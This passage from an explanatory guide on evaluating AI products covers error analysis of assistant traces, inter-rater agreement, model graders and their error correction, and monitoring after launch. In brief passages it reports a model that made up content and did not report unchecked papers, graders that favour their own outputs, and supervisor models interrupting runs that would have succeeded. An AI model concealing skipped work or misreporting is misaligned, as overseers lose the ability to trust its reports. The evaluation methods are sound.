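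Even the stricter rule can miss rare failures. A failure that affects 1% of traces has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of not appearing in 100 random ones, and a 74% chance of not appearing in 30. Saturation is therefore good evidence only that the reader has found the common failures. If a rare failure could do serious harm, someone has to look for it directly, for example by reading unusually long traces or those where the agent kept retrying.

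### An apartment-leasing assistant

Husain has demonstrated the method in public on anonymised conversations from Nurture Boss, a company whose AI assistant answers tenants and prospective tenants for property managers. *How to Master AI Evals*, a transcript of one such demonstration, includes a conversation that looks successful at first. Someone moving from California to Texas accepted the assistant's offer of a virtual tour, and the assistant confirmed a time. But the property had no virtual tours, so the assistant had booked an in-person visit. When the person pointed out that the date was wrong, the assistant booked a second visit without cancelling the first, which left the property manager with two appointments that nobody was likely to keep.

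Husain noted both problems and moved on. Husain says reading a trace like this takes about 30 seconds, because the reader soon knows the assistant's instructions and can skip them. At that pace, 100 traces take 50 minutes, though long agent runs take much longer.

The table follows five failures from the demonstrations to a fix or test. Husain discussed what to do about handoffs and formatting, but the other entries in the last column are illustrative.

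| What happened | Note | Failure mode | Fix or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asked to hear when a one-bedroom with a study became free, and the assistant replied that it had no information | Should have handed off to a person | Human handoff | A model grader that flags missed handoffs |
| A user split one thought across several texts, and the assistant answered the fragments | Conversation breaks down in text messages | Conversation flow | Wait a few seconds for further texts before replying |
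| A user corrected a tour date, and the assistant booked a second tour | Cannot reschedule | Tour scheduling | Let the assistant change bookings, and test that only one remains |
| A text message contained asterisks and square brackets meant for a web page | Web formatting in a text message | Output format | Add an instruction, and search replies for the symbols with code |
| The assistant promised to check on a bathroom and did nothing | Said it would check but didn't | Broken promises | Allow the promise only if the assistant has created a task for staff |

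Husain found around 40 errors in about 100 traces. Conversation flow was a frequent problem, with 17 cases in the podcast demonstration. Husain (2025) reports in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* that conversation flow, handoffs and rescheduling together made up more than 60% of problems at Nurture Boss.

Counts from a sample this small are rough. If the 17 cases came from 100 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 26%. A team can safely conclude that conversation flow failures are more common than a type of failure it saw only twice, but not that a category with 17 cases is more common than one with 14.

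The most common failure isn't always the one to fix first. Husain suggests that a product manager might put handoffs ahead of conversation flow if a missed handoff does more damage. For example, if one in fifty awkward exchanges loses a prospective tenant and one in five missed handoffs does, then 17 awkward exchanges lose about a third of a tenant on average, while ten missed handoffs lose two.

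### Fixes and regression tests

Once a team has chosen a failure mode, it needs to find the cause. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) classified 705 reports of problems from people running open models, using separate lists of 33 detailed categories for symptoms and 27 for causes. The same separation is useful in an office, because two conversations with the same failure mode may need different fixes.

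Some failures have a simple cause. Vo reports that the Nurture Boss assistant sometimes couldn't interpret "tomorrow" because its instructions didn't include the current date. According to Husain, the team sorted the date-handling failures, built tests for them and raised the success rate on requests such as "two weeks from now" from 33% to 95%. Husain's account is a consultant's report on a client and doesn't give the number of test cases. The improvement is still large, and a general score for "helpfulness" would probably not have identified the problem.

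After fixing a failure, a team can keep a regression test, which checks whether the failure comes back. For example, the leasing team could replay the California conversation after every change to the prompt or model and count the bookings. hamel.dev recommends making the obvious fix first and building a labor-intensive test only if the problem persists. A few lines of code can check a definite rule, such as no square brackets in text messages. A judgment, such as whether to involve a person, may need a model grader, which people must first test against their own labels.

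People who know the subject can sometimes find a simple rule for detecting a failure that an engineer would think requires judgment. *Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026), a blogger's critique of tests that nobody uses, describes an AI coach that Teresa Torres built to teach customer interviewing. The coach sometimes suggested questions that were too general, such as asking about someone's typical morning. Torres knew that words like "usually" and "typically" almost always mark such a question. A short piece of code that searched for these words caught nearly everything a human reviewer caught, with almost no false alarms.

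Steve also proposes checking the tests themselves by putting a failure that the team has already fixed back into a copy of the system and seeing whether the scores change. If they don't, the tests would not have caught its return. This check is useful because a test that always passes may mean that the problem is gone or that the test can't detect it. hamel.dev suggests retiring tests that always pass, or running them less often. That makes sense for a grader that costs money on every run, but less so for a code check, which costs almost nothing to keep.

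### Why the standard changes during the reading

hamel.dev advises against writing a detailed rubric, or list of criteria, before reading any traces, because reviewers can become so focused on its items that they overlook everything else. For example, a company's rubric might require its support agent to pass certain refund requests to a person. The agent could do so every time and get full marks, even though customers find the process infuriating. Only someone reading the conversations without a checklist is likely to notice their frustration.

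For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built a tool in which a model proposed criteria and ways to test them, while the user graded outputs with a thumbs up or down. The nine industry practitioners who tried it needed criteria in order to grade, but grading helped them work out what their criteria were. They refined the criteria as they saw more outputs, and some went back to change earlier grades. The researchers called this criteria drift and concluded that people cannot completely determine their criteria before judging some outputs.

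Nine people are a small sample for such a strong conclusion. They also worked on a task the researchers supplied, so some of the drift may have come from getting to know unfamiliar material. But people who know their product well can also drift in their judgments. Husain recounts that Phillip Carter of the software company Honeycomb was evaluating a feature that writes database queries when he realised he had judged certain edge cases inconsistently.

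Organisations often have to state a standard before anyone has read real traces, for instance in a contract with a provider. They can still set the parts they already know, such as a ban on offering virtual tours, and agree on a date to revise the rest once someone has read some traces. They shouldn't compare scores from before and after a revision. Suppose a reviewer passes 90 of the first 100 traces, then decides that a missed handoff counts as a failure and passes only 80 of the next 100. The assistant may not have got worse, and the reviewer has to grade the first 100 again under the new rule to find out.

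A changing standard can also get worse. Someone who has read two hundred stilted replies may begin to accept them, and the grades alone don't show whether that person has become too lenient or has learned what matters. Writing down the reason for each change helps, because a colleague who hasn't read the traces can then ask whether the new rule serves the users or just lets bad replies pass.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

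Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies give the decision to a single expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator". The expert can take advice but has the final say. Husain argues on Lenny's Podcast that committees make the work so expensive that companies stop doing it. For the leasing assistant, the expert should be someone who understands apartment rentals. In many companies, the right person is the product manager. Organisations that work in several fields or cultures may need more than one expert.

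When several people label traces, they need to know how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose Ana and Ben read the same 100 traces. Ana fails 25 of them, Ben fails 20, and they give the same verdict on 85. Some of that agreement would happen even if they handed out their verdicts at random. They would then both fail a trace 5% of the time (0.25 × 0.20) and both pass it 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.80), so they would agree on 65%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

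κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 0 means that two people agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. Ana and Ben agreed on 85% of the traces, but on only half of the 30 that either of them marked as failures. Both marked 15 as failures, Ana alone marked another 10, and Ben alone marked another 5.

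Raw agreement is even more misleading when failures are rare. If two people review the same 100 traces and each marks three as failures, with only one in common, they agree on 96% of the traces, but kappa is about 0.31.

In published studies, agreement varies with the task. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, two researchers labelled what an agent was doing at each step of 20 traces and reached a kappa of 0.81. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, two raters judged whether suspected failures in 35 traces were real, partly real or false alarms. They agreed on 28, which gives a kappa of about 0.63. A high kappa doesn't make the labels correct, because two raters can agree by sharing a mistaken belief, such as that the Texas property offered virtual tours.

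Ana and Ben may disagree because one of them missed a line or was tired, or because nobody has settled the standard. One way to tell is to give them the disputed traces again a week later without showing them their earlier verdicts. If they often reverse themselves, they need more time, fewer traces or a clearer display. If they stick to their verdicts and can explain them, they are applying different rules. Ana may fail the reply about the one-bedroom with a study because a good leasing agent would have followed up, while Ben passes it because every word was true. Averaging their verdicts would not settle what the company wants from its assistant.

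hamel.dev recommends that reviewers label traces independently, then ask which part of the rubric caused each disagreement and what rule would make the next decision clear. They add the rule and relabel the affected traces. If they still disagree, an expert decides and records the reason. Disagreements with a model can be useful in the same way. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), researchers who examined a model's apparent errors found ambiguities in their own rules, and they corrected some of the human labels they had been treating as right answers.

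Using a single expert avoids these meetings, but then nobody finds out that the rule is unclear, and the expert's blind spots become the company's standard. A quick precaution is to have a second person label 30 of the traces independently, with the expert still deciding every disputed case.

Husain and Shankar are most sceptical of outsourcing. Outside labellers don't know what the company wants, can't fully learn it from a rubric, and take what they learn about the product with them when they leave. The crowdworkers described earlier, whose labels moved strongly towards a model's suggestions, partly support this worry. In *How to Master AI Evals*, Husain also warns against giving the job to a company's own software developers, unless the product is for developers. hamel.dev lists exceptions for mechanical tasks, such as checking whether an email address is valid, and for hiring outside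 experts to fill the expert's role. The study company AnkiHub, for example, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its medical content.

### What models can take over

In 2025 Husain and Shankar expected an expert to read around 100 traces. Their guide now sets a minimum of 30. An agent then searches the rest for similar failures, and the expert accepts or rejects each suggestion. Models can also propose categories for the notes and sort new notes into them. On Lenny's Podcast, Shankar recommends including "none of the above" as an option, since notes placed there may reveal a missing category.

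*Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes Error Discovery, a tool that Shankar demonstrated in June 2026. It works through a coding agent, which also builds a screen for reading and annotating the traces (Husain and Shankar, *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, 2026). The agent groups similar traces and picks varied examples for a person to read first. As the person writes notes, the agent updates the list of failure modes and checks earlier traces for each new one. It then uses active learning to choose what the person should read next, picking the traces whose labels would help it most. The tool's instructions restrict it to interactive sessions with a person (ai-evals-course, *error-discovery*, 2026).

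Choosing traces this way finds more failures per hour but distorts the counts. Suppose a reviewer finds three missed handoffs in 30 random traces. The agent then picks 20 similar traces, and 12 of them also contain missed handoffs. The reviewer has now seen 15 in 50 traces, or 30%, but the best estimate of the true rate is still the 10% from the random sample. hamel.dev recommends keeping some random traces in every batch, mainly because an agent that looks for known problems may overlook new ones.

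Husain and Shankar give several reasons for having a person do the first pass. One is that early suggestions from an agent can bias the reader, which fits the evidence on automation bias. Another is that the model lacks context. Shankar was willing to bet that ChatGPT would miss the error in a conversation where the assistant offered a virtual tour, because it had no information showing that the property didn't have any. When Husain tried ChatGPT on a different trace, it flagged that the assistant had ignored the request about the bathroom. It also flagged that the assistant had listed only three apartments, which Husain thought was fine for a text message.

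Newer models are much better at reading traces, but they can't use facts that nobody has written down. Once the expert has noted that there are no virtual tours, a model can check thousands of conversations for replies that offer one. A human first pass is therefore most useful for a new product and becomes less useful as the company records more of what its staff know.

People also learn from reading the records. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025), researchers who tried using models for open coding found it efficient, but two groups argued that skipping the manual work would leave them unfamiliar with their own data. A product manager who has seen only a list of categories may likewise struggle to think of a good fix.

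Other researchers have automated the first pass. For *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 415 initial labels for 1,000 errors. People reviewed every change it proposed and made the final categories. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) combined labels from five models, on the grounds that researchers who rely only on intuition may introduce biases and overlook failures. These are reasonable designs, and a single expert does have those weaknesses. But GPT-5.2 received the correct answer along with each error. A leasing conversation has no answer key, so most of the work is deciding what the assistant should have done.

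Models can also check labels for consistency. For *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex compared the automatic labels on 200 traces with the written definitions. It found that the labels often confused reading code to test a specific suspicion with reading it to understand the program in general. People could easily have missed this because they get tired of rereading definitions.

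### Evidence from outside the course

Many companies have adopted the method, but that is weak evidence that it works better than the alternatives. OpenAI's developer guide recommends open and axial coding on about 50 failing traces and even uses an apartment-leasing assistant as its example, so it is hardly an independent source. Langfuse, which sells software for recording and reading traces, teaches nearly the same steps in *Error analysis*.

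The academic studies are more independent because their open coding comes from social science, not from the course. They show that people can sort failures into categories with reasonable agreement, but they don't compare products built using error analysis with products built using other methods. The improvement in date handling at Nurture Boss is a before-and-after result from one client, and the team might have found the missing date by other means, such as customer complaints. A fairer test would give two teams the same faulty assistant and the same number of hours. One team would read traces, the other would start from a standard set of metrics, and people who didn't know which team had built which version would judge the results.

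An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *we iterate on models we can iterate on evals too*, instead suggests starting with a quick, rough test of perhaps five examples and improving it over time. A team has to read some outputs to improve the test, so the two approaches are more similar than they seem. Five examples are enough to find out that an assistant sends web formatting in text messages, but they have a 59% chance of missing a failure that affects one conversation in ten.

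The time this takes depends on how much a team builds afterwards. Shankar says a weekly session can take 30 minutes once the categories exist. But hamel.dev reports that error analysis and evaluation together took 60–80% of development time in the projects its authors worked on, with most of that time spent on understanding failures.

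## Using models to grade outputs and testing the graders against people

A model grader, often called an LLM judge, is a language model that scores another model's outputs against a criterion. Once the leasing company knows that its assistant misses handoffs, it can use a grader to check every conversation for them, which no employee has time to do. But the grader makes mistakes too, and the company needs to know how many before it relies on the scores.

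### How to build a grader

The first step is to check whether ordinary code can grade the output. If an assistant is asked to save a new contact, for example, a few lines of code can query the database and confirm that exactly one matching record exists. Code gives the same result every time and needs no human labels if it checks the condition directly. A model grader needs at least 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, according to hamel.dev, so it is worth building only for failures that take judgment to recognise.

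A grader should look for one failure mode and answer a pass-or-fail question, such as "Did the assistant hand over to a person when the policy required it?" Marks for overall quality can hide serious errors. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes a test in which model graders marked eight copies of one submission, seven of them with a planted error. The unchanged copy got 95% on average. Only invented data changed the mark substantially, even though another copy's headline misstated the main finding.

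People scoring on a scale from 1 to 5 disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and often choose the middle score. A team that wants more detail can ask several yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply includes each of five required facts.

An expert then labels 100 to 200 outputs for that failure mode. hamel.dev suggests using 10–20% of them as examples in the grader's prompt and another 40–45% as a development set, on which the team compares the grader's verdicts with the expert's and revises the prompt. The team saves the rest for a final test. If it tries thirty wordings and keeps the one that does best on the development set, some of that success will be luck, and only unused examples can show how much. The development and test sets should ideally each contain 30 to 50 good outputs and as many bad ones, so the team usually has to search for extra failures.

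The grader and the expert may disagree because the prompt is badly worded, because the grader lacks a fact, such as that a property has no virtual tours, or because the expert's label is wrong. Someone should read a few of these cases before letting software optimise the prompt, because the software would otherwise tune the grader to match any wrong labels.

### Measuring the grader

A pass-or-fail grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad outputs that it fails. Some guides, including hamel.dev's, call an error a "positive", which swaps the two rates.

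Suppose a grader, measured against an expert's labels, has a true positive rate of 0.95 and a true negative rate of 0.60. It then scores 100 conversations, 80 of which are good.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| **80 good outputs** | 76 | 4 |
| **20 bad outputs** | 8 | 12 |

The grader passes 84% of the 100 conversations, when the true figure is 80%. It agrees with the expert on 88 of them, while a grader that passed everything would agree on 80. The grader wrongly passes 8 of the 20 bad conversations.

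The observed pass rate is made up of good outputs that pass and bad outputs that slip through:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × TPR + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for the true pass rate gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.55 = 80%. It dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders. The formula works only if the grader does better than chance, meaning TPR and TNR add up to more than 1.

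An uncorrected score also understates improvement. If the leasing team raises the true pass rate from 80% to 90%, this grader's score rises only from 84% to 89.5%.

Correcting for a grader's errors matters most when what is being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to classify whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The model correctly classified 87.1% of matching pairs and 96.8% of non-matching ones. After correction, about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers matched. Without correction, the figure would have been about 6%, because most pairs did not match and the grader counted some of those as matches.

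The accuracy of the corrected rate is limited by the labels used to measure the grader. If the leasing company measured its grader on 50 good and 50 bad conversations, the corrected pass rate would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, even if the grader then scored an unlimited number of new ones. If an expert instead labeled 100 randomly chosen conversations and ignored the grader, the estimated pass rate would be within about eight points. With a grader whose rates were both 0.95, the corrected rate would be within six.

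According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader whose two rates are equal can beat human labels alone only if both rates exceed about 85%. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The correction fails when there are very few bad examples. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled bad examples for one film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

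The correction also assumes that the grader's TPR and TNR haven't changed since the expert measured them. It still works if the assistant starts failing more often, but not if the assistant starts failing in ways the grader doesn't detect. It corrects only the total, so the company knows that about 20 of its 100 conversations are bad, but not which 8 of the 84 that passed are bad.

### How many errors models find

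Planted errors can test both models and people. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to a machine learning conference. In one type of error, the abstract claimed a speed-up of 2.5 times but the results gave 2.25. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers and figures. They also gave every group of manuscripts an average score of at least 7 out of 10, including those that human reviewers had clearly rejected with an average of 3.4. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not seen.

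Newer models do much better. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them for about 30 cents per paper, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 found 30. All the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The two experiments used different papers and errors, so the rise from 12 or 22% to 71% doesn't measure progress exactly.

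Litvak didn't count false alarms. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors but made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Some of the other comments were probably valid, since the papers had flaws of their own, but someone would have to read them all to find out.

Performance also depends on how much the model has to check at once. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in academic papers and gave them to Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. The model found 50% of the errors when it received one paper at a time, but 2.8% when it received large batches. In the large batches, it invented absurd insertions that appeared in none of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel", and didn't report that it had left papers unchecked. A company that wants to save money by sending a grader a hundred documents at once should first test it on batches of that size.

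Models have trouble catching subtle errors in law too. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), they caught almost every citation to the wrong case. In the hardest examples, where the citation named the right case but pointed to the wrong passage, they caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of the errors in court opinions. They often accepted a passage because it was about the same topic.

### Diagnosing and correcting an agent's mistake

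In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether models can find and fix the error when an agent fails at customer-service work. The agents worked in a simulated online shop, where they issued refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. The tasks contained traps such as an outdated refund policy or a second customer with the same name.

The researchers collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed and usually failed again when restarted. A second model read the full trace and chose one step and one replacement action. Software then restored the shop to the moment before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue. It did this five times, then five more times with the agent's original action as a control. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action, so failures that the agent would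 have fixed anyway don't raise it.

Of 13 models, xAI's Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised it by 42.9 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 36.1, although the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

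In one run, the agent paid a customer's refunds but sent an email missing required information. Seven models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one in five for the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the last refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then failed every time, compared with three successes in five control attempts, so a wrong correction can do more harm than no correction.

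Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they happened. Each supervisor could replace one action before the agent did something irreversible, without being told whether the run would fail. Each intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but the interventions raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 percentage points. The supervisors also interrupted between one and eight of 25 runs that were going to succeed.

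GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at diagnosing failures afterwards (45.2 points) but was the worst at supervising live (30.6). It often intervened early and made the agent read another document, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. A deployer that wants a model to stop bad refunds should therefore test it on live decisions rather than on its explanations of past failures. The failing agents were small models in an artificial shop, so the exact scores may not apply to stronger agents in a real one.

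### Choosing an AI reviewer

Reviewers can also spoil correct work. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) used saved records of models answering multiple-choice questions and reviewing each other's answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 alone answered 786 of 1,000 questions correctly. Two possible reviewers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, each got 803 right alone, so they looked equally good.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final score |
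|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 786 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |

The team would have done better to skip the review than to use Haiku 4.5 as the reviewer. A company choosing a reviewer should therefore compare the final answers from each review process, and include the answers it would get with no review.

Choosing the best option requires verified answers, which cost money. Bui and Mai show how a company can choose with fewer of them. If every option gives the same answer to a question, the correct answer can't change their ranking, so nobody has to verify it. In sets of 700 questions, their method needed 223 verified answers on average to guarantee a choice within one percentage point of the best. Checking questions in random order took 599, while starting with the questions on which the options disagreed, in random order, took 250. Most of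 the reduction therefore came from checking disagreements first, which any office could do.

On new questions, this way of choosing made answers 2.94 percentage points more accurate than picking the reviewer with the best individual score. It made no difference on a second set of tasks, in which a small model checked numerical reports.

The best available option may still be bad. Bui and Mai also compared two ways of producing 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The two methods gave different figures in only five reports, and both were wrong in all five, so checking those five was enough to show that the methods were equally accurate. When the researchers recomputed the other 43, they found that both methods had made the same error in 35, so each had got only eight of the 48 reports right.

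### Shared errors, self-preference and confident text

The Singapore reports show why agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right. If a grader makes the same mistake about a refund policy as the assistant, it will pass the assistant's wrong answers.

Adding model graders helps less than it would if their errors were unrelated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been unrelated. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Paying for a stronger grader may not solve the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of a cheap classifier's confident errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' errors become more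 alike as the models become more capable.

Litvak's results seem to contradict this, since pooling the general-purpose models raised the number of errors found from 71 to 91 out of 100. But Litvak counted an error as found if any model reported it. This rule suits a search for errors better than a majority vote does, but it also adds up every model's false alarms. The pooled models still missed nine errors, whereas they would have missed fewer than one if each model's misses had been independent of the others'.

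Graders also tend to favour their own outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and each other's answers to medical questions. Every model favoured its own answers, ranking them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other models did. The quality of the answers didn't explain this. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a preference for models from the same company is harder to interpret, because that company's output may be better.

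hamel.dev nevertheless considers it usually fine to use the same model for the task and the grading. Its argument is that answering a narrow pass-or-fail question is a different task from writing the output, and that a test against human labels will reveal any problem. This is reasonable for a question such as whether the assistant handed over to a person. It is riskier to let a model choose between its own draft and a competitor's.

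Plausible explanations can also sway a grader. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models whether answers to questions about images were correct. The models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown without an explanation, but only 29.7% when a plain justification was added. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Measuring TPR and TNR separately reveals the damage that accuracy mostly hides. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient.

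An assertive tone has a smaller effect. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), wording one candidate answer more confidently shifted verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points with ordinary prompts and by at most 2 with the most resistant method. Current graders are also fairly resistant to claims about what other people think. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the typical 2026 model kept its verdict 89% of the time when told that 90% of people preferred one of the answers.

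### Whether graders can replace people

The first argument for replacing human reviewers with model graders is that people do the job poorly. The doctors described earlier caught about a third of a model's errors, and human reviewers get tired, cost more and disagree with each other. On some tasks, model graders already agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI, found 86.7% agreement between its grader and human labellers, and 88.9% between the humans. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), agreement between the graders and five experts fell within the range of agreement among the experts.

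Models can also produce better criticism than experts. Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those by the best human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2 is a year old, and newer models are probably better.

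The main reason to keep human labels as the reference is to check whether a grader works. Its true positive and true negative rates are measured against an outside standard, and if a second model supplies that standard, high rates may only mean that the two models make the same mistakes. People also change their criteria as they read outputs, but a grader tuned to old labels will keep applying the old criteria until someone gives it new labels.

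*It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) warns that a grader looks better when its agreement is measured against a majority vote of people than against one person at a time. On the fairer, one-person comparison, OpenAI's o3 agreed with the human labellers slightly less than they agreed with each other.

A grader's measured agreement with people also depends on which people supply the labels. Diya Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one grader's scores with ratings of the same 1,600 summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. The scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Customers therefore learn very little from a company's claim that its grader "agrees with humans" unless the company also specifies which humans it means.

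Kim and colleagues concluded that AI reviewers complement human ones but can't yet replace them. GPT-5.2's criticisms were better overall, but only 86.2% were correct, compared with 92.3% for the best human reviewers. AI reviewers also repeated each other's criticisms more often than people did, in 21% of pairs compared with 3%, so a panel of them would offer a narrower range of views than a panel of people.

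But human labels aren't always the best reference. Bui and Mai recomputed their figures from the source data, and Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's work, so neither pair needed a person's opinion about each answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time. Human labels are most important where the organisation has to choose the standard itself, such as deciding when a tenant should get to speak to a person.

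People who want to drop human review would have to show that, on a deployer's own outputs, a model grader misses no more serious errors than human reviewers do and raises a tolerable number of false alarms. They would have to test it on omissions and naturally occurring errors as well as planted ones, and show that it stays accurate when the assistant or its users change. They would also have to show that someone would notice if it became less accurate.

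Defenders of human labels also need to show that, when people and the grader disagree, the people are right often enough to justify their cost. That would mean settling the disagreements by recomputation or by what happened later. If the grader usually turned out to be right, the company would be paying for labels that made its reference less accurate. None of these studies ran that comparison on ordinary office work. For now, the evidence supports using human labels to check the grader much more strongly than it supports having a person read every output.

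### Screening by machine, checking by people

The usual compromise is for a model to grade every output while people review the flagged ones and recheck the grader from time to time. Suppose the grader passes 95% of good conversations (a TPR of 0.95) and flags 60% of bad ones (a TNR of 0.60). If it screens 1,000 conversations, 200 of which are bad, it flags 160, and 120 of those are bad. People read 160 conversations instead of 1,000, but they never see the 80 bad ones that passed.

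Having people read only the flagged conversations may still be better than having them read everything. Reviewers who catch a third of errors would find 67 of the 200 by reading everything. To match that, they would have to recognise 67 of the 120 errors in the flagged conversations, or 56%. That seems achievable if the grader marks the passage that caused the flag and the reviewers use the time they save to read more carefully.

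The grader is less useful when failures are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 conversations are bad, it flags about 56, of which 6 are bad. Reviewers who find that nine flags in ten are false alarms may stop taking them seriously. The company then needs a grader that flags fewer good conversations (a higher TPR), even if it misses a few more bad ones.

Most model graders are too slow to run before the user sees a reply. hamel.dev recommends fast code checks for failures that the software must block, and graders for measuring quality afterwards. A grader can still check a drafted letter before the user sees it if the letter can wait an hour.

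To recheck the grader, the company has to check outputs that passed as well as ones that failed. In the first example, a random sample of 100 passed conversations should contain about ten bad ones. If an expert finds twenty, either the assistant or the grader has got worse, and the company can tell which from new labels for both good and bad outputs. It should recheck the grader on a schedule as well as after its own changes because, as Litvak notes, providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. The expert should label the sample without seeing the grader's verdicts, which may otherwise influence the labels, as happened with the crowdworkers.

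## Watching a system after launch and responding to incidents

A test before launch covers one version of a system on inputs that somebody chose. After launch, the inputs change, providers update their models, and users make new kinds of requests, so a deployer has to keep monitoring the system.

### How a system that passed its tests can fail later

A system that hasn't changed can become less accurate when its inputs change. Suppose the leasing company's assistant answers 98% of questions about tours correctly, but only 80% of questions about subletting. In spring, when 5% of questions are about subletting, its overall accuracy is about 97%. In September, when the students arrive, that share rises to 40% and overall accuracy falls to about 91%.

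Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, point out that a hospital may not always know when a vendor has updated a model. A deployer can look for such changes by running the same few hundred test inputs every night and comparing the pass rates. Differences in wording are weak evidence of an update, because wording varies from run to run anyway.

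Users change what they ask based on the answers they get. Someone who received a quick, correct answer about parking may come back to ask about breaking a lease, a harder question with more at stake. The company's own staff may also start using the assistant for jobs that nobody tested, such as drafting eviction notices.

### What practitioners told NIST

Practitioners agree that they should monitor deployed systems but disagree on how. Rao and colleagues documented this in the NIST report introduced earlier (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026). They reviewed 87 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts, and one with 157 attendees from companies, universities and other organisations. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments into themes, much as an expert sorts notes on traces.

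The result was six categories of monitoring. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Category | Question | Example for a leasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of tours booked for the right date |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | How often replies arrive late or not at all |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Whether tenants understand what it can and can't do |
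| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to obtain another tenant's details |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether replies respect housing law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of applicants fare worse across many buildings |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. Participants wanted to know who was using a system, what they were trying to do, and how their behaviour changed as they got used to it. A chatbot may need to meet different standards when it answers a doctor than when it answers a child, but the operator often can't tell which it is talking to without collecting personal information.

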